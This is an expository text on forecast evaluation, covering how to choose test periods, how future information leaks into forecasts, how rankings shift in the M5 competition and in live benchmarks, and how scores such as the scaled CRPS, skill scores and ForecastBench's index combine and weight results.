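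A change in difficulty doesn't alter the difference between two forecasters' scores if it affects both scores equally, but it does if one model handles the change better. On a benchmark of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, five models forecasting 96 hours ahead had almost the same mean squared error, between 0.381 and 0.391. When Feng and colleagues sorted the windows of one variable by difficulty, TimesNet, a neural network, did better on the hard ones, while DLinear, a simple linear model, caught up and sometimes led on the easy ones. The ranking of the two in a new period would then depend on how many hard windows it contains. Feng and colleagues' difficulty measure uses the actual future values, so it can sort past windows but can't predict whether tomorrow will be hard.

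### Long averages and local averages

Someone who must use one price model for five years needs a long average to estimate its overall merit, preferably over a period that includes every kind of condition the model is likely to face. If they can switch models every morning, they care more about which one is better now, and can use a local average of recent score differences, which is less precise but more current.

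In the crisis example, a bidder could compute the average difference over the last 28 days each morning and use whichever forecaster is ahead. B leads on this average from the third day of the crisis, so the bidder uses B from the fourth. After the crisis ends, A takes 26 days to regain the lead, and the bidder uses the worse forecaster throughout that time. The rule still does well over the year because the bidder uses B on 33 of the 36 crisis days.

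| Choice of forecaster | Average CRPS compared with always using A |
|---|---|
| Always B | €0.28 lower |
| Leader of the last 28 days | €1.01 lower |
| B exactly on crisis days | €1.18 lower |

The last row requires a signal that is available before the auction and identifies crisis days perfectly. In practice, a high gas price might come close. Choe and Ramdas describe a 2006 test by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White for comparing forecasters' accuracy given the information available at the time of the forecast. A bidder who can predict eₜ from that information doesn't have to wait for B to win several days before switching.

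The 28-day rule looks good partly because the example leaves out luck. Suppose luck adds a standard deviation of €6 to each day's score difference. The standard error of a 28-day average is then €1.13, which is larger than A's advantage of €1 on normal days. Even when all 28 days are normal, the average would put B ahead 19% of the time. A seven-day average would react to a crisis sooner, but it would put B ahead 33% of the time when all seven days are normal.

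Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir (2017), in *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity*, faced the same trade-off when they compared four regional climate models with observed daily temperatures in Europe. A climate model produces one simulated temperature per day, not a distribution, and isn't meant to match the weather on a particular date. Comparing single days would ignore how variable the simulated climate is, and pooling all the days would mix summer with winter. They therefore used the simulated temperatures from a window around each day as that day's predictive distribution and scored it against the observation. The resulting "moving scores" show how a model's performance changes over time, and their averages rank the models overall.

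The window has to be short enough for the climate to be roughly stationary within it, but long enough to contain a usable sample. Erhardt and colleagues chose the length from the data, using an algorithm to find dates when the mean or variance of the observed temperatures changed, with at least 11 days between them. In the simplest version, the window length was the median distance between these dates. Price forecasters already issue distributions, so an evaluator would need such windows only for averaging score differences, but could choose their length in a similar way. The windows in the climate study also include days after the one being scored. That works for evaluating the past, but a bidder choosing a forecaster for tomorrow has data only up to today.

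If the recent history is short, evidence from similar series can help. Choudhry and colleagues compared two approaches on 41 benchmark configurations, choosing one version for all the series or choosing one for each series based on its own record. The joint choice did better on average for all three models they tested, especially where individual series had little history. For a bidder, the closest equivalent would be to include recent scores from neighbouring markets, provided the same conditions affect them. The later section on testing covers confidence sequences and the fluctuation test, two ways to judge whether a change in a running average is more than chance.

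## Choosing the test period

An average score describes only the period it comes from. In the crisis example, most 28-day tests ranked the two forecasters in the opposite order from the full-year test. An evaluator therefore must choose carefully which days to score, and then forecast each of them as if its prices were still unknown.

### Replaying a year of auctions

Suppose an evaluator has five years of hourly prices and wants to compare two models for the day-ahead auction. The procedure is:

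1. Fix the test period before computing any scores. Here it is the fifth year, with 365 forecast origins and 8,760 prices.
2. Choose each model's settings on earlier data, for example by fitting candidate versions to the first three years and scoring them on the fourth.
3. Place the first forecast origin at 11:00 on the last day of the fourth year. Fit both models to the data that a bidder had at that moment, and issue 24 distributions for the next day.
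4. Move the origin forward by one day, add the newly published prices to the history, refit the models if their users would refit them daily, and forecast again.
5. Continue to the end of the year without changing the settings.

Forecasters call this a rolling origin. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, contrast it with a fixed origin, from which the model forecasts the whole test period at once. A fixed origin at the end of the fourth year would give only one forecast for each horizon, so the result would depend heavily on what followed that date. It would also test forecasts up to a year ahead, whereas a bidder needs forecasts for the next day.

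The history used for refitting can grow with each new day (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest day (a rolling window). Lago and colleagues give the example of forecasting the Nordic price for 15 February 2017. A model with a two-year rolling window and daily refitting is trained on prices up to 14 February. A model fitted only once, before their test period began in late December 2016, is never trained on later prices, even when it forecasts the end of 2018. They criticise studies that fit a model once and score it over a whole year, because a company using the model would normally refit it, often daily. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning models often take in new data as inputs but are refitted only occasionally, because refitting is slow. A test can use either schedule if the model's users will follow the same one.

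The best window length varies by market. In Lago and colleagues' tests, the mean absolute error of a linear model was 12% higher with eight weeks of history than with four years in the Pennsylvania–New Jersey–Maryland market, but about 1% lower in the Nordic market. An evaluator who tries several lengths on the test year and reports the best one overstates how well the model would have performed in use.

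To avoid tuning their neural network on the test period, Lago and colleagues ran 1,500 trials of different settings on the four years before it, using the last 42 weeks of those years to compare the trials. They then kept the settings fixed and refitted the network every day. A company that buys the winner of a large model comparison likewise needs a fresh period to find out how good that model is.

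### Information from after the origin

Future data can enter a forecast by accident. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, so no forecast can beat repeating the last value. They tested a method that splits the series into slow and fast components and forecasts each separately, looking 20 steps ahead from each of 50 origins.

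| Forecast | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 3.46 |
| Components computed once from the whole series | 3.12 |
| Components recomputed at each origin from past data only | 5.65 |

The method appeared to beat the best possible forecast because the slow components were computed from the whole series and so contained information about its later values. Without that information, the method was much worse than repeating the last value.

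In a price model, the same thing happens if the evaluator rescales all five years of prices by their overall mean before splitting them, or gives the model the actual wind power instead of the wind forecast available at 11:00. Lago and colleagues' datasets avoid the second mistake by pairing prices with day-ahead forecasts of quantities such as demand and wind generation. A subtler error is to use the average demand for the whole of day d−1, which isn't known until midnight, after the auction for day d has closed.

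### Why four weeks are too few

Lago and colleagues reviewed research on electricity price forecasting and found that the typical study tested its method on four weeks, one from each season. Some used a single week, and one used a single day. Lago and colleagues give three reasons why four weeks are inadequate.

The first is cherry-picking. Researchers whose model handles price spikes badly could choose weeks with few spikes. Lago and colleagues believe that most researchers wouldn't do this, but the convention makes it easy. With 13 weeks in each season, there are 28,561 ways to choose one from each. Suppose two forecasters are equally good and luck gives each day's score difference a standard deviation of €6, as in the earlier example. The difference averaged over a week then has a standard deviation of €2.27. Someone who picked the most favourable week for one forecaster in every season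 could report, on average, a lead of about €3.80 per megawatt-hour over the other.

Randomly chosen weeks avoid this bias but may still be unrepresentative, because conditions vary so much within a season. Some winter weeks have plenty of sun and wind, and others have almost none.

Four weeks also tend to miss rare events that have large effects on prices, such as several power stations being under maintenance at once. If such an episode lasts five days and comes once a year at a random time, four separate test weeks have only a 12% chance of overlapping with it. If one of the weeks contains the whole episode, the episode makes up 18% of the test days but only 1.4% of the year.

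Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least one year. Their open datasets include a two-year test period for each of five markets: the Nordic countries, Belgium, France, Germany and part of the United States. Each period is 104 weeks, so every day of the week counts equally. They measure the errors of point forecasts, but the argument about the choice of days applies just as well to scores of distributions.

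With the same €6 of random daily variation, the standard error of the average score difference is €1.13 for four weeks, €0.31 for one year and €0.22 for two years. The second year improves precision only modestly. Its greater benefit is another winter and another chance for something unusual to happen.

### One competition, five windows

The M5 forecasting competition, held in 2020, shows how much a ranking can depend on which four weeks are scored. Entrants forecast 28 days of daily sales for 30,490 product-store combinations at ten Walmart stores. The organisers also scored totals at eleven higher levels, such as departments, single stores and all ten stores together, and weighted the twelve levels equally. A public leaderboard gave entrants immediate feedback on one 28-day window, and the final ranking used the next 28 days.

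Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested five models on five consecutive 28-day windows, the last two of which were the competition's own. Like nearly all the top entries, two of the models train on the sales of many products together and add up the product forecasts to get the totals. Ma and Fildes trained each on all the products at once, whereas the top five teams trained separate models for each store, category or department. The recursive version forecasts one day ahead and feeds each forecast back in to get the next, while the direct version forecasts all 28 days without feeding any back. The middle-out model forecasts the sales of each department in each store, then divides them among the products. The other two models use a separate regression for each series. The table shows M5's error measure, in which lower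 is better, and the last column is the plain average of the five windows.

| Model | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 (public) | Window 5 (final) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Direct | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Middle-out | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Regressions, added up | 0.852 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
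| Regressions at every level, reconciled | 1.032 | 0.779 | 0.594 | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.813 |

The recursive model came first in the public window and third in the final one, while the direct model came third and then first. Their averages over all five windows are almost the same, so the competition's two windows gave opposite and equally misleading impressions of them. The middle-out model came first in neither of the competition's windows, but it was first in the other three and has the best average. Ma and Fildes built it after the competition, so hindsight may have improved its results.

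They conclude that such swings make M5's final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-place team was surprised by its result because its method, a variant of the direct model, had done poorly in earlier windows. The winning team's combination of six models scored 0.518 in the final window but did worse than the middle-out model in the four earlier windows, though once by only 0.001.

The scores are stable for individual products, where the recursive model came first in all five windows, but the scores for totals swing from window to window. Something that affects a whole store or region, such as extreme weather, pushes the errors for many products in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling. If the errors for 30,490 products had equal variances and an average correlation of just 0.001, the variance of the total error would be more than 31 times as large as with independent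 errors. Adding more products doesn't solve the problem because they all share the same 28 days, just as adding more hours from a single day doesn't.

These are errors of point forecasts. The rerun doesn't cover M5's separate track for quantile forecasts, so it doesn't show whether rankings by pinball loss would have changed as much.

### Measuring the stability of a ranking

In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) propose a measure for this problem called rank stability. The evaluator ranks the same methods on several datasets that should give the same ranking, such as different periods of one series, and averages the correlations between the rankings.

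For the five models in the table, the rank correlation between the public and final windows is 0.6, and the average over all ten pairs of windows is 0.62. The correlation between the public and final windows is this high even though the winner changed, because the two regression models stayed in fourth and fifth place and a rank correlation treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom.

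Hewamalage and colleagues applied the measure to the actual M5 entries. When they split the series at random into two halves, the rankings of the top five entries had an average correlation of only 0.29. When they split the 28 days in half instead, the rankings of the top 50 entries in the two halves had a correlation of −0.14. The horizon may explain part of the second result, since some methods may forecast better one or two weeks ahead and others three or four. But for individual products the same split in time gave a correlation of 0.74, so the horizon is unlikely to be the main cause.

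A stable ranking isn't necessarily useful. As the M5 analysis points out, ranking the entries alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Averaging M5's errors over all series without weights gave correlations close to 1, but only because the thousands of individual products outweighed the totals that a retailer may care about most. An evaluator of price forecasts could rank the models separately for each quarter of the test year and report the correlations alongside the overall average. Low correlations would suggest that a different year might produce a different order.

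### Counting windows

Recent benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models differ greatly in how many forecasts they score per series. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic data from services run by the payment company Alipay and moves the forecast window forward one step at a time. Each hourly series has 552 test values, so a 48-hour horizon gives 552 − 48 + 1 = 505 windows. GIFT-Eval, an older and widely used benchmark, takes at most 20 non-overlapping windows per series.

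The 505 windows contain much less information than 505 separate windows would, because neighbouring windows share 47 of their 48 hours. The whole test period is the 23 days from 28 July 2023, which has room for only 11 separate 48-hour windows. Twenty non-overlapping windows of that length would cover 40 days. Xue and colleagues are right that dense windows make the error estimate for each series more stable, because the result no longer depends on where the windows start. But the estimate is still only for those 23 summer days, and adding more windows within them would give no information about winter. QuitoBench also reports errors only for point forecasts.

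Day-ahead price forecasts avoid this overlap because each origin covers a separate day. For any benchmark, evaluators should report the dates of the test period and the number of windows.

### Live benchmarks

The safest way to keep future information out of a forecast is to issue it before the outcome exists. Several benchmarks launched in 2026 work this way. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub, such as the number of changes submitted to 400 popular projects, and scores them when the real counts arrive. Its forecast origins are exactly one horizon apart, so the test windows don't overlap. The first leaderboard covered outcomes up to 12 February 2026, only four days after the first origin for hourly series, and Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to shift as more origins accumulate. A forecast that repeats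 the previous season's values had the fifth-best average rank of eleven on point error and the worst on CRPS, so results from point forecasts don't necessarily carry over to distributions.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader live benchmark with 17 datasets on subjects including weather, rivers, traffic and financial markets, and reports results for the 10 with reliable data. It compares its CRPS ranking of pretrained models with those of three static benchmarks, which have fixed test data: GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and the benchmark from *It's TIME* (2026), which contains 50 new datasets. The static benchmarks gave similar rankings, with Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live benchmark, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 ranked highest, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were near the bottom.

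Changing conditions are only one possible explanation for the difference between the live and static results. The live results cover ten datasets over about a month, and those datasets differ from the ones in the static benchmarks. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on squared error but was close to the simple statistical methods on CRPS, so its problem was the spread of its forecasts, not their centre.

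The rankings also changed within the live benchmark, where the lead on CRPS passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the time-series version of TabPFN over four consecutive weeks in the summer of 2026. Moirai-2.0, which led the one-month table, isn't among them, probably because the two results cover different dates or combine the datasets differently. A week is such a short test that some reshuffling is likely even if no model's quality changes. In the earlier example with €6 of daily luck, a seven-day average picked the wrong forecaster a third of the time. The weekly results are therefore a good reason not to choose a model from one week's leaderboard, but they are weak evidence that the models' relative quality changes from week to week.

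Models join live benchmarks at different times. A model released in July may have been trained on June's outcomes, so Wen and colleagues score each model only on data published after it joins. Models then have different test periods, so their averages aren't directly comparable. Wen and colleagues therefore rank models over the same recent day, week or month, or compare each pair only on the tasks both forecast.

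### What a long test period costs

A one-year test with daily refitting requires 365 fits for each model. If one fit takes an hour, that is about 15 days of computing, or about 30 for the two-year period Lago and colleagues use. Because the test uses past data, an evaluator can shorten the wait by running the fits for different days in parallel. Lago and colleagues also suggest that a model needing more than 30 to 60 minutes is unlikely to suit the auction. If the computing still takes too long, the evaluator can refit every model weekly, but this handicaps models that benefit most from fresh data. Refitting one model daily and its competitor weekly would make the comparison unfair.

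Older data may no longer resemble the present. Lago and colleagues' test periods end between 2016 and 2018, before the energy crisis of 2022 and the move to quarter-hourly prices. They remain useful for comparing new methods with published ones, but a company choosing a model for next year is better off with a period that ends as recently as possible. It can keep a long period and still see recent changes by reporting the average score difference for each quarter as well as for the whole period. These quarterly averages can't anticipate a sudden change. Hewamalage and colleagues warn in their guide for data scientists that a rolling origin would also greatly underestimate the future error if such a change occurred.

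Pretrained models create a further problem, because their training data may include the test period. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, looked for signs of this in forecasts of how often people search for 120 topics on Google. They compared errors before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. After that date, the language models' errors rose by 12% and 15%, while those of two pretrained time-series models, whose training data didn't include these series, rose by less than 2%. The small change for the time-series models suggests that the later period wasn't much harder to forecast, so the most likely explanation for the rise in the language models' errors is that they had seen the earlier data in training. Liu and colleagues recommend scoring each model only on dates after its training data end.

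For a new model, that leaves a very short test period. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) used three pretrained models, Chronos-2 and two versions of Timestral, to forecast hourly carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity in nine Nordic price zones, up to 96 hours ahead. Mistral AI released Timestral on 15 October 2026 without disclosing its training data. Nicolaysen therefore used two test periods, a long one that may overlap the models' training data and a short one that certainly does not. Before making any forecasts with the pretrained models, Nicolaysen fixed the design, the analysis code and the smallest difference each test could reliably detect, and had them timestamped so that others could check that they came first.

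| | 2025 test | Test after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Daily origins | 361 | 14 |
| Could the models have seen the data? | Possibly | No |
| Smallest detectable difference (percentage points) | 0.41 | 2.99 |
| Lead of the pretrained models over two simpler models (percentage points) | 0.95 to 1.35 | 0.73 to 1.33 |

The pretrained models had lower mean absolute percentage errors by similar amounts in both tests. In the short test, however, every lead was below the minimum the test could detect, so Nicolaysen reported these results as "not determined". This is more informative than calling the models equal, because the short test could not have confirmed even a lead twice as large.

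The short test also compared the pretrained models' CRPS with that of one of the simpler models, a standard statistical model called SARIMA. The pretrained models scored between 1.07 and 1.12 and SARIMA scored 1.42, a statistically significant difference under the test Nicolaysen had chosen in advance. Nicolaysen cautions that part of the gap may come from SARIMA's quantiles, which assume a normal distribution.

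Nicolaysen's system now issues forecasts every day, so the unseen test period will keep growing. By the square-root law, detecting a lead of one percentage point would take about 62 daily origins, or two months, if the coming months are about as noisy as 2025.

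## Combining scores across hours, days and series

A one-year test of hourly day-ahead price forecasts produces 8,760 scores for each forecaster, and several times as many if it covers several markets. Most evaluators take a plain average, which gives every hour the same weight. Some hours still affect the result far more than others, because scores and the differences between forecasters' scores tend to be larger when prices are hard to forecast.

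### What a plain average weights

If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who issues that distribution has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. The expected score is €2.82 in a quiet hour with a standard deviation of €5 and €28.21 in a volatile hour with a standard deviation of €50, so one volatile hour adds as much to the expected total as ten quiet ones.

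This entropy cancels when the evaluator compares two forecasters on the same hours, but the penalty for a mistake also grows with σ. Forecasting twice the true standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.092σ, which is €0.46 in the quiet hour and €4.58 in the volatile one. Suppose a test has ten quiet hours and one volatile hour. Forecaster A doubles the standard deviation only in the volatile hour, and forecaster B doubles it only in the quiet hours.

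| Total extra penalty over the 11 hours | A, wrong in one hour | B, wrong in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Log score | 0.32 | 3.18 |

A and B do equally well under the CRPS. Under the log score, the extra penalty depends only on the relative error in the spread, so B's total is ten times A's.

The chance variation in scores also grows with σ. If the standard deviation of each hour's score difference is proportional to σ and the hours are independent, the volatile hour contributes 2,500/2,750, or 91%, of the variance of the total. The average over these eleven hours is therefore little more reliable than the result of a single hour.

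The problem is worse when the series have different units. Reporting demand in gigawatts instead of megawatts divides its CRPS by 1,000. Demand then has almost no effect on an average that also includes prices, although the ranking of forecasts on demand alone stays the same.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, studied how a small forecast error proportional to the true spread changes the expected score. Suppose the true distribution has standard deviation σ, and the forecast's mean is off by t × r₁σ and its standard deviation by t × r₂σ, where r₁ and r₂ are fixed numbers. For small t, the extra expected penalty is approximately s × t². They call a score locally scale invariant if s is the same for every σ. The log score is locally scale invariant. For the CRPS and the absolute error, s is proportional to σ, and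 for the squared error it is proportional to σ².

A stronger requirement would be that perfect forecasts get the same score at every σ. Bolin and Wallin reject it because such a score would have to ignore sharpness. Instead they propose the scaled CRPS, which as a penalty is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the average distance between the forecast's draws and the price by the average distance between two draws. Without the logarithm, a forecaster could lower the penalty by stating an enormous spread, as with the squared error divided by the variance. In the example above, doubling the standard deviation costs 0.137 in every hour, quiet or volatile, so A's extra penalty is 0.14 and B's is 1.37.

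Bolin and Wallin's proof that the score is proper works for any proper score S with only positive penalties. The new score is S(F, y)/H(F) + ln H(F), where H(F) is the entropy of the forecast F.

1. If the true distribution is G, the expected new score is S(F, G)/H(F) + ln H(F). Since S is proper, S(F, G) is at least H(G), so the expected new score is at least H(G)/H(F) + ln H(F).
2. For a positive number c, the function c/x + ln x has its minimum at x = c, where it equals 1 + ln c. The expected new score is therefore at least 1 + ln H(G).
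3. A forecaster who reports G gets exactly 1 + ln H(G), so no other report does better.

Applying this to the CRPS gives twice the scaled CRPS plus a constant. The scaled CRPS needs only the two average distances that the ordinary CRPS uses, so an evaluator can compute it from simulated prices.

Bolin and Wallin also simulated 500 series of 600 outcomes whose volatility changed over time, and counted how often each average score ranked the true model ahead of models with too much or too little spread. The log score and the scaled CRPS did almost equally well. The plain CRPS did considerably worse because a few volatile stretches dominated its average, so the other outcomes contributed less to the ranking.

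The scaled CRPS has its own weakness, which is that it gives a large weight to surprises in hours when the forecaster was confident. If the price lands €80 from the mean, a normal forecast has a scaled CRPS of 15.0 if its standard deviation is €5 and 3.5 if it is €50. The plain CRPS values are much closer, at €77 and €54. Bolin and Wallin also propose versions that cap the distances, but the cap has to be a fixed amount, such as €100, so it can't limit the penalty for a miss that is small in euros but large relative to the spread of a quiet hour.

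### When volatile hours should count for more

Bolin and Wallin give an example where scale dependence is useful. If a model forecasts the number of disease cases in each county, large counties have more cases and larger errors. Scaling the errors would remove the weighting by population, so each person in a small county would carry more weight than each person in a large one.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer who loses €1 per megawatt-hour for each euro of forecast error. One error of €50 costs as much as ten errors of €5, and the plain CRPS gives them the same total weight. If the buyer purchases different amounts in different hours, the evaluator can multiply each hour's CRPS by the planned volume. The weighted average is still proper as long as the volumes are fixed before the prices are known.

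The scaled CRPS is better for judging which model describes the price process more accurately overall, or for combining a market with large price swings and a calm one. The root score in *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) is a compromise, in which the penalty for a given relative error grows with the square root of σ. The volatile hour in the example would then count as much as about three quiet ones.

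### Dividing by a benchmark

A common way to put series on one scale is to compare each score with that of a simple benchmark. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as chance, the most recent observations or the long-run climate. With scores as penalties and zero for a perfect forecast, the skill score is

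1 − (forecaster's average score) / (benchmark's average score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the benchmark and negative for one who does worse. In the German price study that left out the factor of 2 in the CRPS, the best neural network has a skill score of 1 − 1.299/3.585, or 0.64, against the naive forecast, since the missing factor cancels in the ratio.

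Averaging separate ratios can change the order of the forecasters, although dividing all their averages by the same number can't. Suppose a benchmark scores 2 on one series and 20 on another.

| | Score on series 1 | Score on series 2 | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Forecaster A | 1 | 30 | 1.41 | 1.000 |
| Forecaster B | 1.9 | 22 | 1.09 | 1.025 |

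By the ratio of averages, A is 41% worse than the benchmark and B is 9% worse. By the average of ratios, A matches the benchmark and is slightly ahead of B, because A's score on series 1 is half the benchmark's. That gain of one point offsets a loss of ten points on series 2.

The average of ratios also depends on how good the benchmark is. If the benchmark had scored 4 instead of 2 on series 1, A's average ratio would be 0.875 and B's 0.788, so B would come first, although neither forecaster's scores changed. With a geometric mean, A gets √(0.5 × 1.5), or 0.87, and B gets √(0.95 × 1.10), or 1.02. Changing the benchmark multiplies both by the same factor, so A stays ahead. But a near-zero score on a single series can dominate the geometric mean.

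### Why skill scores are usually improper

Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper. The benchmark's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives more weight to outcomes that the benchmark predicted well, and a forecaster can take advantage of this.

Suppose the benchmark gives a 20% chance of a negative price, and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The benchmark's Brier score is 0.64 if the price is negative and 0.04 if it isn't. A forecaster who states p and is judged by the ratio of the two scores has an expected ratio of

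0.3 × (1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.7 × p²/0.04.

The expected ratio is smallest at p = 0.026, where it is 0.46, compared with 1.80 for the honest forecast of 30%. A forecaster judged on this one hour would therefore do best to report almost no chance of a negative price.

The incentive weakens when the evaluator divides the forecast's average score over many periods by the benchmark's average, because a single outcome hardly changes the benchmark's average. It disappears if the divisor is a number fixed in advance, such as the benchmark's average score in the previous year.

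Subtracting the benchmark's score doesn't change the forecaster's best report, even for a single hour. The benchmark is already fixed when the forecaster reports, so its score depends only on the outcome. The difference keeps the units of the original score, however, so volatile hours still count for more.

### Skill that comes from pooling

The benchmark has to suit each case. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where useful weather forecasts are impossible. Daily temperatures have a mean of α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate, so they contain no information about any particular day. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

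The event's long-run frequency across the two islands combined is 50%. An evaluator who uses this as the benchmark finds skill that grows with α. When α = 1, the event happens 84% of the time on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who states each island's frequency gets an average Brier score of 0.13, against 0.25 for the benchmark, so the skill score is about 0.47.

The same can happen with prices. Suppose prices are negative in 40% of Sunday noon hours in spring and in 2% of winter evening hours, and the test has equal numbers of each. A forecaster who always gives 40% for the first group and 2% for the second has a skill score of 0.22 against a benchmark that always forecasts the overall frequency of 21%. Against a benchmark that accounts for season and hour, the skill score is zero. Any model that accounts for season and hour gets a higher skill score against the overall frequency,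 which makes mediocre models look good and shrinks the apparent gap between them and better ones.

Pooling also changes how much each place counts. In a second experiment, Hamill and Juras forecast whether temperatures would exceed 2. The forecasts for island 1 had no skill, and those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. They measured skill with the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts by their hits after subtracting those expected by chance. When both islands had a standard deviation of 1, island 2 scored 0.42 and the two together scored 0.19. When they raised island 2's standard deviation to 3, it scored 0.53 and the combined score rose to 0.50. Temperatures above 2 had become common on island 2 but were still rare on island 1, so island 2 supplied more than 98% of the hits.

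The effect was large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the continental United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. When they pooled all locations, the score was 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results, it was about 0.28.

They suggest several remedies:

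- Compute the benchmark separately for each group of cases with a similar climate. This removes the false skill in the first island experiment but not the uneven weighting in the second.
- Compute a skill score for each group and average them, weighted by the number of cases. This fixes both problems, but a small group can produce an extreme value.
- Change the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a price above the 90% quantile for that hour and season.

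Hamill and Juras also advise checking, before scoring anything else, that a forecast of the long-run climate gets a skill score of zero. A pooled benchmark would fail this check on the islands.

### Missing forecasts

Average scores over different sets of hours aren't comparable, because a poor forecast for a quiet hour can have a lower CRPS than a perfect forecast for a volatile one. A forecaster who submits forecasts only for quiet hours can therefore appear better than a more accurate rival who forecasts every hour.

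The simplest way to handle missing forecasts is to compare each pair of forecasters only on the cases both answered. This can discard many cases, and it still favours someone who skips the hours where their model is weakest. The alternative is to fill each gap with a substitute forecast announced in advance. A naive forecast is a reasonable choice for prices, because a power company without a working model would probably fall back on one. If the substitute is too good, a weak forecaster gains by skipping hours.

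### Forecasters who answered different questions

Participants in forecasting tournaments often choose which events to forecast, so they may share few or no cases. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a participant's average Brier score depends on those choices. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate the forecasters' expertise and features of the events, such as their difficulty, at the same time.

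ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests language models on real future events, faces the same problem because models join at different times. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half from prediction markets and half generated from datasets such as economic statistics. The benchmark originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores, but it now adjusts for each question's estimated difficulty.

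*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found from the benchmark's code that, on the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's. The adjusted score is still proper for each question.

Database questions have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster's level, a question's difficulty and noise. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecaster P scores 0.02 lower than forecaster Q on the questions they share, and Q scores 0.01 lower than forecaster R on other questions. The method estimates that P is 0.03 better than R, even if P and R share no questions.

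ForecastBench then converts the average adjusted score to the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Thirty-nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, answered questions in July 2024. Dominus reports that on the 57 market questions resolved by August 2026, they had a raw Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score. The benchmark adds 0.0769, the average difficulty of all the market questions, which gives 0.0596. The index is then (1 − √0.0596) × 100, or 75.6.

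The square root makes the index improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called it strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and later corrected this. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected index by stating 100%. With ten independent questions, the best report is very close to 70%. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average score. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would rank them by absolute error instead.

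The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The new questions were harder, so the number the benchmark adds back rose by 37%. Index values are comparable only if they come from the same date.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. When the market's Brier score was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067, so subtracting the full 0.1 makes anyone who answered more hard questions look better than they were. For the superforecasters, the resulting error was about 0.0006, too small to matter against a lead of 0.0173.

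A bigger concern, raised in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, is that the comparison with humans is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark, raises a similar concern. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also warns that an extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, and announces a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

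The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. Head-to-head comparisons don't require estimates of question difficulty, but both sides must answer the same questions in every season.

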